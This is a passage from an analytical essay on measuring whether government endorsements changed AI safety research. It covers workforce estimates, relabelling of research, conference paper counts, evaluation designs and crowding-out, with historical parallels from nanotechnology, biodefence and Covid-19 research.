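Other barriers come more from how universities work. For example, researchers have to study human participants to find out whether an AI system's explanation helps a doctor. The questionnaire in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists possible obstacles to such research, including a lack of funding, time or advisers, difficulty complying with ethics rules, and doubts about whether researchers' usual journals and conferences would accept the results. Publication habits can also discourage slow work. A researcher interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI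 for Social Impact Research* (2025) described doctoral students who spend months getting a system into use, with no clear route to a paper, while their peers publish three papers a year. That study concerned AI for social problems, but students who test the safety of real systems are in much the same position. A fellowship pays their rent but doesn't change how their publication records compare with other students' when they apply for jobs.

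### How many people work on AI safety

According to the most detailed public estimate, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The estimated number in technical research rose from 300 to about 600, and the number in other work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to about 500.

The analyst who produced the estimate listed organisations known for work on AI safety, looked at their websites and judged how many of their staff worked on it. This is a sensible start, but the results are rough. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice in the technical list. Of the 489 people in the non-technical list, about 290 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, so some of the apparent fivefold growth probably comes from a more complete list. Technical staff grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025.

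The larger problem is that the method misses people, including professors who spend half the week on safety but do not advertise it, and staff at most Chinese research institutes. University groups account for only about 130 of the 620 technical staff in 2025. An academic in the field objected that the total is really the number of people at AI safety organisations, and thought it left out many more people than it wrongly included. The figure is therefore least reliable for academics, the group an official endorsement is supposed to influence.

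A count of company staff suggests how large the gap may be. In March 2026, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gave a rough estimate for the leading AI companies, which Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports as about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their staff. The 2025 estimate had only 85 technical safety researchers at the first three and did not list xAI. The companies hired in the six months between the two counts, but they are unlikely to have quadrupled their safety teams, so most of the difference must come from definitions and missing names. Using the larger number in the 2025 list would raise the technical total from 620 to about 900.

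There appears to be no 2026 estimate of how many people work in the whole field. A funder could produce a better estimate for universities by asking departments every two years how many people work on each of a short list of specific research questions.

### Whether governments had anything to do with it

No study appears to isolate the effect of a government statement on careers in AI. Until recently, most academics thought of alignment as a fringe subject, but interest among young researchers has grown. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that universities had no shortage of students for it.

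Governments made most of their endorsements in the same few years, but so much else happened then that the timing proves little. ChatGPT made AI's abilities obvious to students, and companies hired safety researchers at high salaries. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and MATS depends on private donors with similar aims. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have only limited interest in alignment research.

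Governments affect careers most clearly as employers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not exist before 2023, was the largest employer in the 2025 list of technical organisations, with an estimated 50 researchers, and had about 25 more people in governance. Some of those researchers would have worked on safety anyway, and some left universities to join, so the gain to the field is smaller than the headcount.

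### The pull of industry

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so a government that doubled it would still leave students with about two-fifths of that salary. Students also leave academia for access to the most capable models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on these models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

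Whether this is a loss depends on what the government wanted. A graduate who joins a company's safety team still works on safety, and may have more influence on real systems than a professor does. If the government only wanted more people working on safety, the fellowship succeeded.

But the original argument for public money was that companies would underinvest in research whose benefits everyone shares, and companies also control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If publicly trained researchers join AI companies, a government that wanted independent checks on those companies has paid to train people who can no longer publish such checks freely.

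Departures also reduce the number of people who can teach. Suppose six of the eight doctoral students in the earlier example join companies and two become professors. If each professor trains ten students over a career, the two will have trained twenty, more people than the original programme brought in. If all eight leave, the government has to start again with the next group.

Universities can't match company salaries, so they would do better to compete on what companies find hard to offer, such as the freedom to choose a question and publish the answer. Public computing clusters and negotiated access to companies' models would remove one practical reason for leaving academia. Universities could also offer part-time appointments. A company researcher who supervises two doctoral students one day a week keeps the company salary, and the students get an adviser who knows how the systems work.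 The university would have to make sure the employer has no say over what those students publish.

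## Measuring whether the research changed

Suppose the number of papers on AI safety doubles in the five years after a ministry endorses the subject. Some of those papers may describe the same kind of research as before in new terms, and all of them might have been written without the endorsement. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the research changed before explaining why.

### The prefix "nano"

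When President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, chemists and physicists had been studying matter at the scale of atoms and molecules for decades. They could apply for the new money without changing their work much. *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) reported that Congress had earmarked $2.4 billion for the initiative, and that Eric Drexler, who had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, complained that scientists were relabelling old work. Drexler was not a neutral judge of what deserved the name, because he had a more ambitious idea of the subject, in which machines would build objects atom by atom.

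But people inside the field described much the same thing. In Slate's *Why I’m Suffering From Nanotechnology Fatigue* (2016), a researcher who had worked on such particles since 1989 recalled that chemists and materials scientists became "nanotechnologists" almost overnight, at least in public. A colleague called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". The researcher also thought the money had led to amazing discoveries, so relabelling and real progress can evidently happen together.

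Kurath and Maasen (2006), in *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, found a similar mixture in interviews with fifteen leading scientists who study the health effects of tiny particles. Toxicology was entering the new field while continuing its previous research and defining its topics only vaguely. Some of the scientists wanted to found a new discipline of "nanotoxicology", and others wanted to keep old and new work clearly apart. The "nano" label seems to have lost some of its appeal later, since Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) noted that researchers were packaging their ideas as "nano" less often.

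The evidence above is all testimony. Jung and Lee (2014), in *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research*, instead looked for a measurable change in US nanotechnology patents filed between 1996 and 2007. They compared American universities with other research institutions before and after the National Nanotechnology Initiative began. After it began, the universities drew more on knowledge from industry, branched out less into novel technologies, worked on a narrower range of subjects and became less likely to produce breakthroughs.

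If patents are a fair guide, the initiative changed the research itself, making it less novel. But relabelling could explain part of this result. If universities began to describe ordinary inventions as nanotechnology, the average nanotechnology patent would look less novel even if nobody had changed projects. Patents would also be a poor measure for AI safety, where most academic results appear only as papers.

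### Projects that changed more than their papers

The European Union funds research in programmes of about seven years, and its health programme has moved steadily towards work closer to patients and hospitals. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, examined whether the research itself had shifted too. They trained a text classifier on hand-sorted projects, then used it to assign 26,510 European and American projects to five levels, from basic biology to health policy. They did the same for the resulting papers.

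In the European programme that covered 2008 to 2014, roughly a fifth of the projects were basic biology. In the next one, Horizon 2020, less than 5% were, and more than a third dealt with health management and policy. Basic biology's share of the papers also fell, but by much less, and it remained substantial. In the NIH programmes used for comparison, where applicants mostly chose their own topics, the mix of projects and papers changed little.

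Applicants may have presented laboratory biology as health policy to win the grant. But the papers could look more biological than the projects even if everybody did what they had promised, because a biology laboratory might publish ten papers from a project while a health policy team publishes two and a report for the ministry. The classifier might also label proposals and papers differently because people write them for different purposes.

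The last possibility looks the weakest. The same study covered the European Research Council, which funds scientists' own ideas without themed calls. The classifier labelled more than 80% of the council's life science projects and more than 70% of the resulting papers as basic biology, so it does not seem to overcount basic biology in papers generally. Its labels differed from the experts' on about 18% of projects, however, so a figure like "less than 5%" is rough.

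The NSF could make this mistake with its programme on safe AI. A list of awards mainly shows what applicants promised. If AI researchers behave like the Europeans, the summaries of the eleven winning projects would overstate how much the research changed.

### Words that disappear

Researchers also relabel their work to avoid certain terms. An NPR analysis, summarised in GBH's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017), found that "climate change" was becoming less common in NSF grant summaries and "extreme weather" slightly more common. In August 2017, according to Scientific American, an official at a government laboratory asked an ecologist to remove "climate change" from the abstract of a proposal on salt marshes.

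The second fall was much steeper. The news site Grist found "climate change" in the titles or abstracts of 889 NSF grants in 2023 and only 148 in 2025. (Grist gives the fall as 77%, but its counts imply 83%.) The NSF approved fewer such grants, but part of the drop reflects a change in wording. Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" in proposals, and that grants obviously about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a similar change at the NIH, using a sample of 17,701 grants and a longer list of words.

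Researchers can keep using a label after the pressure to adopt it has ended. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms, switched from "climate" to "coastal resilience" during the first Trump administration and never switched back. An evaluator who searched for "climate" in 2022 would have missed this work, although by then nobody was discouraging the word.

The most careful study of such editing is Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), *Still funded, no longer counted*. In 2025 NIH staff began asking grantees to remove wording about diversity from continuing projects. The NIH also uses software to calculate its spending on each of more than 300 subjects from project descriptions, so the agency was editing the text it used for these calculations. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, all of which kept their funding, 99.4% of those with an unchanged summary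 stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

The NIH's published spending on minority health fell from about $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. In the part of the budget that Xie and colleagues analysed, funding for continuing projects that lost the minority health label after such an edit was equal to about a fifth of the net fall.

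It is harder to say whether the research changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects and found that 49 had changed an aim or another substantive part of the study, while 20 had changed only the wording. Records of clinical trials, which the NIH did not edit, changed less. Projects that dropped a population's name registered new trials naming that population about as often as projects with unchanged summaries (6.4% against 6.2%). Their existing trials dropped the population from the entry criteria more often (7 of 45 cases against 5 of 105), but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

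The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. An evaluator needs a record that researchers made for some reason other than pleasing the funder. AI has no equivalent of a trial registry, but many groups publish dated code and data, and relabeling an experiment is much harder in code than in an abstract.

### How to test for relabelling

The evaluator can compare a researcher's papers from before and after the call in three respects.

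| Compare | Sign of relabelling | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The same experiments and measurements under a new introduction | An old method can answer a new question |
| References | New citations only in the introduction | Safety and other AI papers appear at the same conferences |
| Authors | The same team with the same skills | A funder may have required new partners |

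An engineer who used to prove that a power grid stays stable under a conventional controller might later publish the same proofs with a paragraph on trustworthy AI. That would only relabel the research. If the engineer instead replaces the controller with a learning algorithm and looks for conditions in which it fails, the research has changed, even though most of the mathematics is the same.

Changes in methods are the best evidence but the slowest to check, because somebody has to read the papers. References are easy to count by computer. The pivot measure in the previous section compares journals, which is too coarse here. Comparing individual cited papers would work better, especially those cited in the methods and results, where authors have less reason to add a fashionable reference. Changes in authorship are the weakest sign. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* describes how American grant programmes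 came to emphasise projects with physicists and biologists on the same team, so a new name on a nanotechnology paper may mean only that the funding rules favoured adding one.

A blind test would be fairly cheap. For each of 50 grantees, an evaluator takes one paper from before the call and one from after, deletes the dates and words such as "safe" and "trustworthy", and asks a specialist which paper does more to answer the question in the call. If only the vocabulary changed, the specialist should pick the later paper about 25 times, and would pick it 32 or more times by luck in only about 3% of tests. Running the same test on researchers who never applied would show whether the field was moving in that direction anyway.

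### Capability research sold as safety

In AI the usual charge is that companies and academics present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned this into something measurable. They took a set of chatbots and collected their scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. From these they calculated one capability score for each model *i*:

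capability(*i*) = Σ *B*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

Here *B*(*i*, *j*) is model *i*'s score on test *j*, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis chooses the weights *v*(*j*) that best separate the models from one another. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation between the chatbots. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely the models' ranking on a safety test matched their ranking on capability.

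On MT-Bench, a conversation test often used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation with general ability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment tests were much like additional tests of ability. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

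A high correlation between scores on a safety test and general ability does not prove that a particular paper is relabelled capability work. The correlation describes differences between whole models, and a new technique might still make one model safer at the same level of ability. Comparing two models of equal general ability, one with the technique and one without, would check this directly. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, since a test can be unrelated to ability and also useless.

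Sometimes research keeps the "safety" label after its purpose has changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard way to build chatbots. Counting all of these as safety papers would overstate the growth of safety research.

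### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful count of AI safety papers covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety (misaligned systems and risks from the most advanced models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

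| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share is more informative than the number, because the conferences themselves grew more than fourfold. Even so, safety's share rose about 25-fold.

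Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The next largest are alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, the safety of several AI systems together, and deception have between 30 and 60 papers each. Seven smaller subfields account for the remaining 80. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

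AI control, which seeks to limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, has only nine papers. The American Action Plan of 2025 named control alongside interpretability and robustness. Of the three, control is the best for judging the plan's effect, because an increase from so few papers would be easy to see.

The classifier read only titles and abstracts, where relabelling is easiest. The centrality scores are a partial check on this, because the average score should have fallen as the number of papers rose if authors were merely adding safety to their abstracts. The dispute over capability work affects alignment training most. Removing that whole subfield would be far too strict, but even that lowers the share for all eight years only from 4.2% to 3.4%, so the subfield cannot explain most of the growth.

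A government that endorsed transparency and accountability would learn little by measuring only the share of research classified as safety. Most work on explanations and fairness is classified under other categories, and the distinction between interpretability and explainability is unclear.

The makers also searched the text of the safety papers for names from a list of dedicated safety organisations and funders. They found a link in 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve for 2026, a fall from 56% to 16%. Nine papers are a weak baseline, but most of the later growth came from people outside these organisations. A ministry that wants newcomers would welcome that, though researchers relabelling their existing work as safety could produce much the same figures. MATS, the mentoring programme, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46),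 and Google DeepMind (42).

The published results give no figure for any government funder, including the NSF, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union. Among private funders, Open Philanthropy is far ahead, with acknowledgements in 120 papers. The code is public and authors usually thank their funders by name, so adding the main public agencies to the search would be fairly easy. That would show how much of the field governments pay for, though not how much of it they caused.

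### A broader count with slower growth

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking group at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on AI safety worldwide. It found 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese author. Over those years, the American number grew by 66% and the Chinese number by 365%. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew by about 4,000% over the same period, from 9 to 370.

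The two counts measure very different things. American authors contributed to 21% of the Observatory's articles, which implies a total of about 56,000, nearly a hundred times as many as the 585 safety papers at the conferences in those six years. Much of the difference must come from the Observatory covering more journals and conferences. Its definition of safety also seems to be wider. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, has 93 articles in the Observatory's count, more than the chipmaker Nvidia, so the count probably includes much work on the reliability of vehicles and machines.

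A wide definition includes research that was already common in 2019 and so couldn't grow 40-fold in five years. The conference count starts from nine papers on what was then a fringe subject. India's growth of 1,481% in the Observatory's figures may be partly due to a similarly low start.

The right count for an evaluator is the one that matches the endorsement. If a minister praised reliable AI in general, the Observatory's figures are a closer match, and they are less favourable. Accepted papers at the three conferences more than tripled between 2019 and 2024. If American AI research as a whole grew by more than 66% in that time, safety in this broad sense became a smaller share of it.

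### What the dates can tell

The American research plan of 2016 called for work on safety. Three years later, the three conferences accepted nine safety papers. Much of the work the plan called for is classified here under reliability and fairness, but the plan had no visible effect on research into misaligned systems.

The largest jump came in 2024, when safety's share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration followed almost a year later. Conferences accept papers months after submission, so the submission deadlines matter more than the year of publication.

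| Conference | Papers due | Time since ChatGPT | Time since Bletchley |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | Before it | Before it |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | 2 months | Before it |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | 6 months | Before it |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | 10 months | Before it |
| ICML 2024 | February 2024 | 14 months | 3 months |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | 18 months | 7 months |

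Authors at ICLR 2024 had finished their papers before either endorsement. In the conference count, all three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, which suggests that the jump had already begun at ICLR. Authors at the other two conferences had at most seven months to react. Some could have done so, because a small experiment on a language model can take a few weeks, but grants cannot have contributed much to the jump. The NSF took its first proposals on safe AI in May 2023, and a student hired on one of the resulting grants would have had less than a year to produce a paper.

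ChatGPT's release fits the dates better than the endorsements do. It gave researchers a powerful system to study and a reason to worry about it, and companies and private funders were hiring at the same time. The endorsements could have contributed to the continued rise in 2025 and 2026, when enough time had passed for them to have an effect. But so much else had changed by then that the dates can't distinguish their effect from that of the other changes.

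The American retreat from the 2023 order in January 2025 has had no visible effect on the overall share so far. Researchers submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2025 and both 2026 conferences after the retreat, and the share still rose to 8.3%. The retreat may still have done harm. Grants from 2023 were still paying for research, and the published results do not separate American papers from others, so growth elsewhere could hide a decline in the United States.

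### Near misses

To go beyond dates, an evaluator needs to estimate what researchers would have done without the endorsement or the grant. For grants, the evaluator can do this by looking at the losing applicants. Reviewers' scores are partly luck, so if a competition funds eleven proposals, the twelfth-ranked proposal is probably about as good as the eleventh. Later differences between researchers just above and just below the cutoff are therefore likely to come from the money. Myers's comparison of NIH winners and losers uses the same idea.

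A single competition with eleven winners is too small for a useful comparison of winners and losers. Britain's Alignment Project was larger, funding 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals and leaving 41 without a grant. Its board used judgement as well as scores, but it could still identify the proposals it found hardest to decide on. In three or four years, somebody could check whether the applicants funded in those close decisions had published more on alignment than the ones turned down.

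Even a perfect comparison of this kind measures only the effect of winning a grant, which is part of what an endorsement does. In the Swedish calls that Mancuso and Broström studied, unsuccessful applicants moved towards the topic almost as much as the winners. A near-miss comparison would have shown almost no effect, although the calls may have shifted the research of everyone who applied. To measure that wider effect, the evaluator also has to compare applicants with similar researchers who didn't apply.

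### Comparing countries

Nobody narrowly misses a ministerial speech, so for the statement itself the comparison has to be between countries or topics. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which Jung and Lee applied to nanotechnology patents. It subtracts the change in a group without the policy from the change in a group with it:

effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

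The numbers in this example are invented. Country A endorsed AI safety in 2023 and country B did not. The figures are the share of each country's AI papers that concern safety.

| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (endorsed) | 2.0% | 6.0% | +4.0 points |
| Country B (did not) | 1.5% | 4.5% | +3.0 points |
| Estimated effect | | | +1.0 point |

The comparison attributes three of country A's four points to whatever also happened in country B, such as the release of ChatGPT, and one to the endorsement.

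The one-point estimate assumes that the two shares would have risen by the same number of percentage points without the policy. If country A's share was already rising a quarter of a point a year faster than country B's before 2023, that trend alone would account for the full point after four years. The effect also disappears if the shares would otherwise have grown by the same proportion, because both tripled. An evaluator should therefore collect several years of figures from before the endorsement, and choose between percentage points and proportions before seeing the result. The comparison could also understate the effect, because researchers in country B can read country A's announcement and some may act on it.

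Comparing real countries is harder because so few withheld their endorsement. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, so signing it cannot explain why their safety research grew at such different rates. An evaluator could instead compare how much each country did after signing, or when it acted.

Woolley and MacGregor (2022), in *Science, technology, and innovation policy timing and nanotechnology entrepreneurship and innovation*, used the second method to study 71 countries. Countries that started national nanotechnology programmes later had a smaller share of the world's nanotechnology papers, patents and firms, but those with large programmes after the technology had become established had a larger share. Neither result clearly shows cause and effect. Woolley and MacGregor note that a country may start early because it already has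 the necessary scientists, who would have published anyway.

A ministry could build a better comparison into the endorsement by choosing at random which research questions to name. If its advisers had drawn up 20 precise questions and the minister was willing to name ten, the ministry could record how many papers already address each of the 20, then draw the ten by lot. The other ten would serve as the comparison, in the same country and the same years. With so few questions, only a large effect would be detectable, and the effect would look larger than it was if researchers dropped the unnamed questions to take up the named ones. Ministers may dislike leaving their priorities to chance, but if the advisers think all 20 questions are equally good, choosing by lot won't make the list worse.

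## What an official priority crowds out

Researchers who take up a question that a minister has named as a priority usually stop working on something else. Counting new safety papers therefore overstates what the country gained, because it ignores the papers those researchers would have written instead. Economists call this loss crowding out. Whether a government should risk it depends partly on who is better at choosing research topics, which is an older dispute.

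### Polanyi and Weinberg

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that no central authority can choose research topics as well as scientists who follow one another's work. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes away a share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together, so the helpers do better at one table, where each can see every piece that goes in and look for the next step it makes possible. Scientists follow one another's progress in the same way by reading published papers. A supervisor who told all the helpers where to look would limit the group to what the supervisor could do alone.

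Polanyi had watched an attempt at central guidance of research fail. In 1945 the committee that advised the British government on university grants asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. The society's committees drew up lists, and its council sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there told him that the chemistry committee had recommended a school of analytic chemistry. The recommendations were close to an official endorsement without money, and by his account they had almost no effect.

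Polanyi also thought that nobody could foresee which research would be useful. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio for a technical use of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb followed within months. He concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it". The bomb is an awkward example because a centrally directed government project built it. But Polanyi's argument is about university science in ordinary times. He set aside research in government and industrial laboratories, and accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

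*Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg, 1963) made the opposite case in the same journal. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that once science takes a large share of public money, somebody has to choose between fields. If scientists refuse, politicians and budget officials will do it for them. In his view, experts can judge whether their field is ready for progress and whether its people are competent, but they are badly placed to say why the public should fund it over another. A panel of oceanographers will always recommend more oceanography, since "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same".

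Weinberg therefore proposed three criteria from outside the field. Research has technological merit if it serves a technology worth having, scientific merit if it sheds light on neighbouring sciences, and social merit if it serves human welfare. People can accept these criteria and still disagree about how a field rates. Weinberg gave high-energy physics low marks. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European laboratory for that subject, replied in *Two open letters* (1964) that he accepted all three criteria but disagreed with that rating.

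The recent growth of AI safety research partly supports Polanyi's view that scientists can coordinate by responding to each other's results. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences jumped before the endorsements of 2023 could have had much effect, as one would expect if researchers were responding to ChatGPT. But this coordination only works if researchers can see what others have found, and companies keep much of what they know about their most capable models secret. In Polanyi's account, scientists also reward work that is accurate, original and interesting to other scientists, so they have little reason to test one safeguard against a thousand slightly different attacks, even if the public needs the result.

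Companies will pay for some safety testing, because they lose customers when a chatbot misbehaves. They have less reason to pay for methods that would help their rivals just as much, or for research that might show their own products are unsafe. An official priority is easiest to justify for these two kinds of work.

On Weinberg's criteria, AI safety has great social merit if the severe risks are real, which is disputed. The field's readiness is also doubtful. Weinberg thought the behavioural sciences mattered to every part of human life, but that a small budget was enough for the time being because their researchers did not clearly see how to attack the important problems. AI safety specialists name uncertainty about what to work on as one of their bottlenecks, so a sceptic could argue that a small budget is enough for their field too, for now.

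### Money for biodefence

An official priority can take money, people or attention away from other topics, and it can narrow the range of approaches within the favoured topic. People argue most about the money, and the best-documented dispute is over funding for research on germs that terrorists might use.

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government greatly increased its spending on biodefence research. In early 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the NIH, complaining that this had drawn funding away from other work on microbes. They had counted grants before and after the increase. The last column of the table corrects for their second period being eight months shorter.

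| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change with periods of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Microbes used as laboratory models | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that spent the biodefence money, replied within two weeks in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It pointed out the unequal periods and objected that the microbiologists had used records from only four review panels, when up to 30 handled grants on how bacteria work. It mainly argued that the roughly $1.5 billion a year was new money, which the government would otherwise have given to another agency. NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence had grown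 by more than half between 2000 and 2005.

For the institute as a whole, NIAID had the better evidence. The number of its non-biodefence research grants fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. But spending on the non-biodefence grants rose, which fits NIAID's explanation that each grant had become more expensive.

NIAID was less convincing about the microbiologists' own area of research. It showed that the total number of grants on bacterial physiology had risen, but that total included biodefence grants, so research on harmless laboratory bacteria could still have shrunk. Opinion was also divided within the NIH. The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 NIH researchers wrote a separate letter about funding, in which they avoided blaming biodefence.

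Relabelling also accounts for some of the apparent boom in biodefence research. Before 2003 the general microbiology budget paid for research on anthrax and plague. When the biodefence budget took over those projects, it freed general microbiology money for other grants. The biodefence budget also paid for work on tuberculosis, influenza and salmonella, which the microbiologists had listed, or would at least have recognised, as important to public health.

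### A fixed budget and a growing one

A hypothetical example shows why the two sides could disagree so sharply. An agency funds 100 AI projects a year at $1 million each, and three of them concern safety. It then reserves $10 million for safety, and the three safety teams apply for that money.

| | Safety projects | Other projects | Change in other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 97 | |
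| The $10 million comes out of the existing budget | 10 | 90 | −7 |
| The legislature adds $10 million | 10 | 100 | +3 |
| The legislature adds $10 million, but only 104 teams can do good work | 10 | 94 | −3 |

If the budget is fixed, other research loses seven projects rather than ten, because the agency was already funding three on safety. If the agency gets an extra $10 million, other research gains three projects, which is what NIAID said had happened in microbiology.

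The gain disappears if good teams are scarce and the safety call gets ten of them. The agency could still spend the money, but six of its projects would go to teams that cannot do the work well.

The gain also depends on what the legislature would have done without the priority. Suppose it would have added $10 million for AI research of any kind. The agency would then have funded 107 other projects, so reserving the money for safety still displaces seven of them. NIAID's budget tables cannot settle this, because they record only what the government did.

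Public money can also bring in other money. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (2016), compared funding across scientific fields at American universities. When federal funding for a field rose by 1%, funding from non-profits rose by about 0.4%, from industry by about 0.5% and from state and local governments by about 0.2%. A successful department attracts every kind of funder at once, and they tried to allow for this, though it is hard to do completely.

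Official support for AI safety research appears to have attracted outside money, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy for the NSF's programme on safe AI and company contributions to Britain's Alignment Project. But Open Philanthropy was already funding safety research. If it would otherwise have given the $5 million to another safety group, the NSF programme attracted the money without increasing total funding for safety research.

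### People

Weinberg thought talent would run short before money did. In 1963 the United States had too few doctors. He partly blamed the government's willingness to support students who took a PhD but not those who took a medical degree, which led bright people who would once have treated patients to go into biological research instead. His main complaint about high-energy physics was also that it took brilliant people who could have done more for other sciences.

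NIAID did not deny that microbiologists were moving into biodefence. It answered that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza experts had helped with SARS without harming influenza research. This is reassuring about moves between closely related subjects, but it offers little evidence about researchers who have to leave their subject altogether.

The Covid-19 pandemic drew in scientists from much more distant fields. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, sorted 3.6 million papers from 2019 and 2020 under about 28,000 subject headings. They measured how closely each heading was related to Covid by how often the two appeared on the same paper (96% for loss of taste). Output under the most closely related headings rose more than sixfold. Output under unrelated headings fell by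 10–12%, and reports of clinical trials under those headings fell by 24%.

Scientists also used their existing grants for Covid research. Under the headings most closely related to Covid, the number of papers that acknowledged a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled. No funder could have awarded those grants for work on Covid. A new priority can therefore draw on money that the government gave for something else, even if no official changes the budget.

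The fall of 10–12% probably overstates what Covid research displaced, because it simply compares 2020 with 2019. In 2020 universities also shut their laboratories, hospitals suspended trials, and journals hurried Covid papers into print ahead of others. *Collateral damage* compares publication rates for 14 medical and 14 non-medical keywords. If competition from Covid research had been the main cause, the medical rates should have dropped more, but both groups fell by similar amounts.

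An endorsement of AI safety draws researchers far less strongly than a pandemic does, and it doesn't force any laboratory to close. But few people can do the work. The best count of technical safety staff is between 600 and 900, so a government that suddenly funded 200 more posts would have to fill many of them from neighbouring parts of machine learning or from companies' safety teams.

### Attention

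Readers' time and journals' pages are limited too. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production* (Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues, 2021) projected that nine leading medical journals would have published 1,632 studies on subjects other than COVID-19 between February and December 2020. They published 1,344, which was 18% fewer.

Journal editors, like legislatures, can sometimes make room for a new priority by increasing the total instead of cutting other subjects. *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ* made room for Covid by publishing less on everything else, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published about as much on other subjects as before and added Covid on top. A tenth journal, *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, more than doubled its weekly output on other subjects. Raynaud and colleagues left it out of the projection as untypical;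 including it would have made the shortfall smaller.

Recognition based on citations is harder to expand. One widely used index labels the top 1% of papers in each field and year "highly cited". According to *Citation advantage of COVID-19 related publications* (2022), Covid papers took so many of these places that only 0.83% of other papers got the label. About one in six authors who would normally have earned it did not, although their work was no worse.

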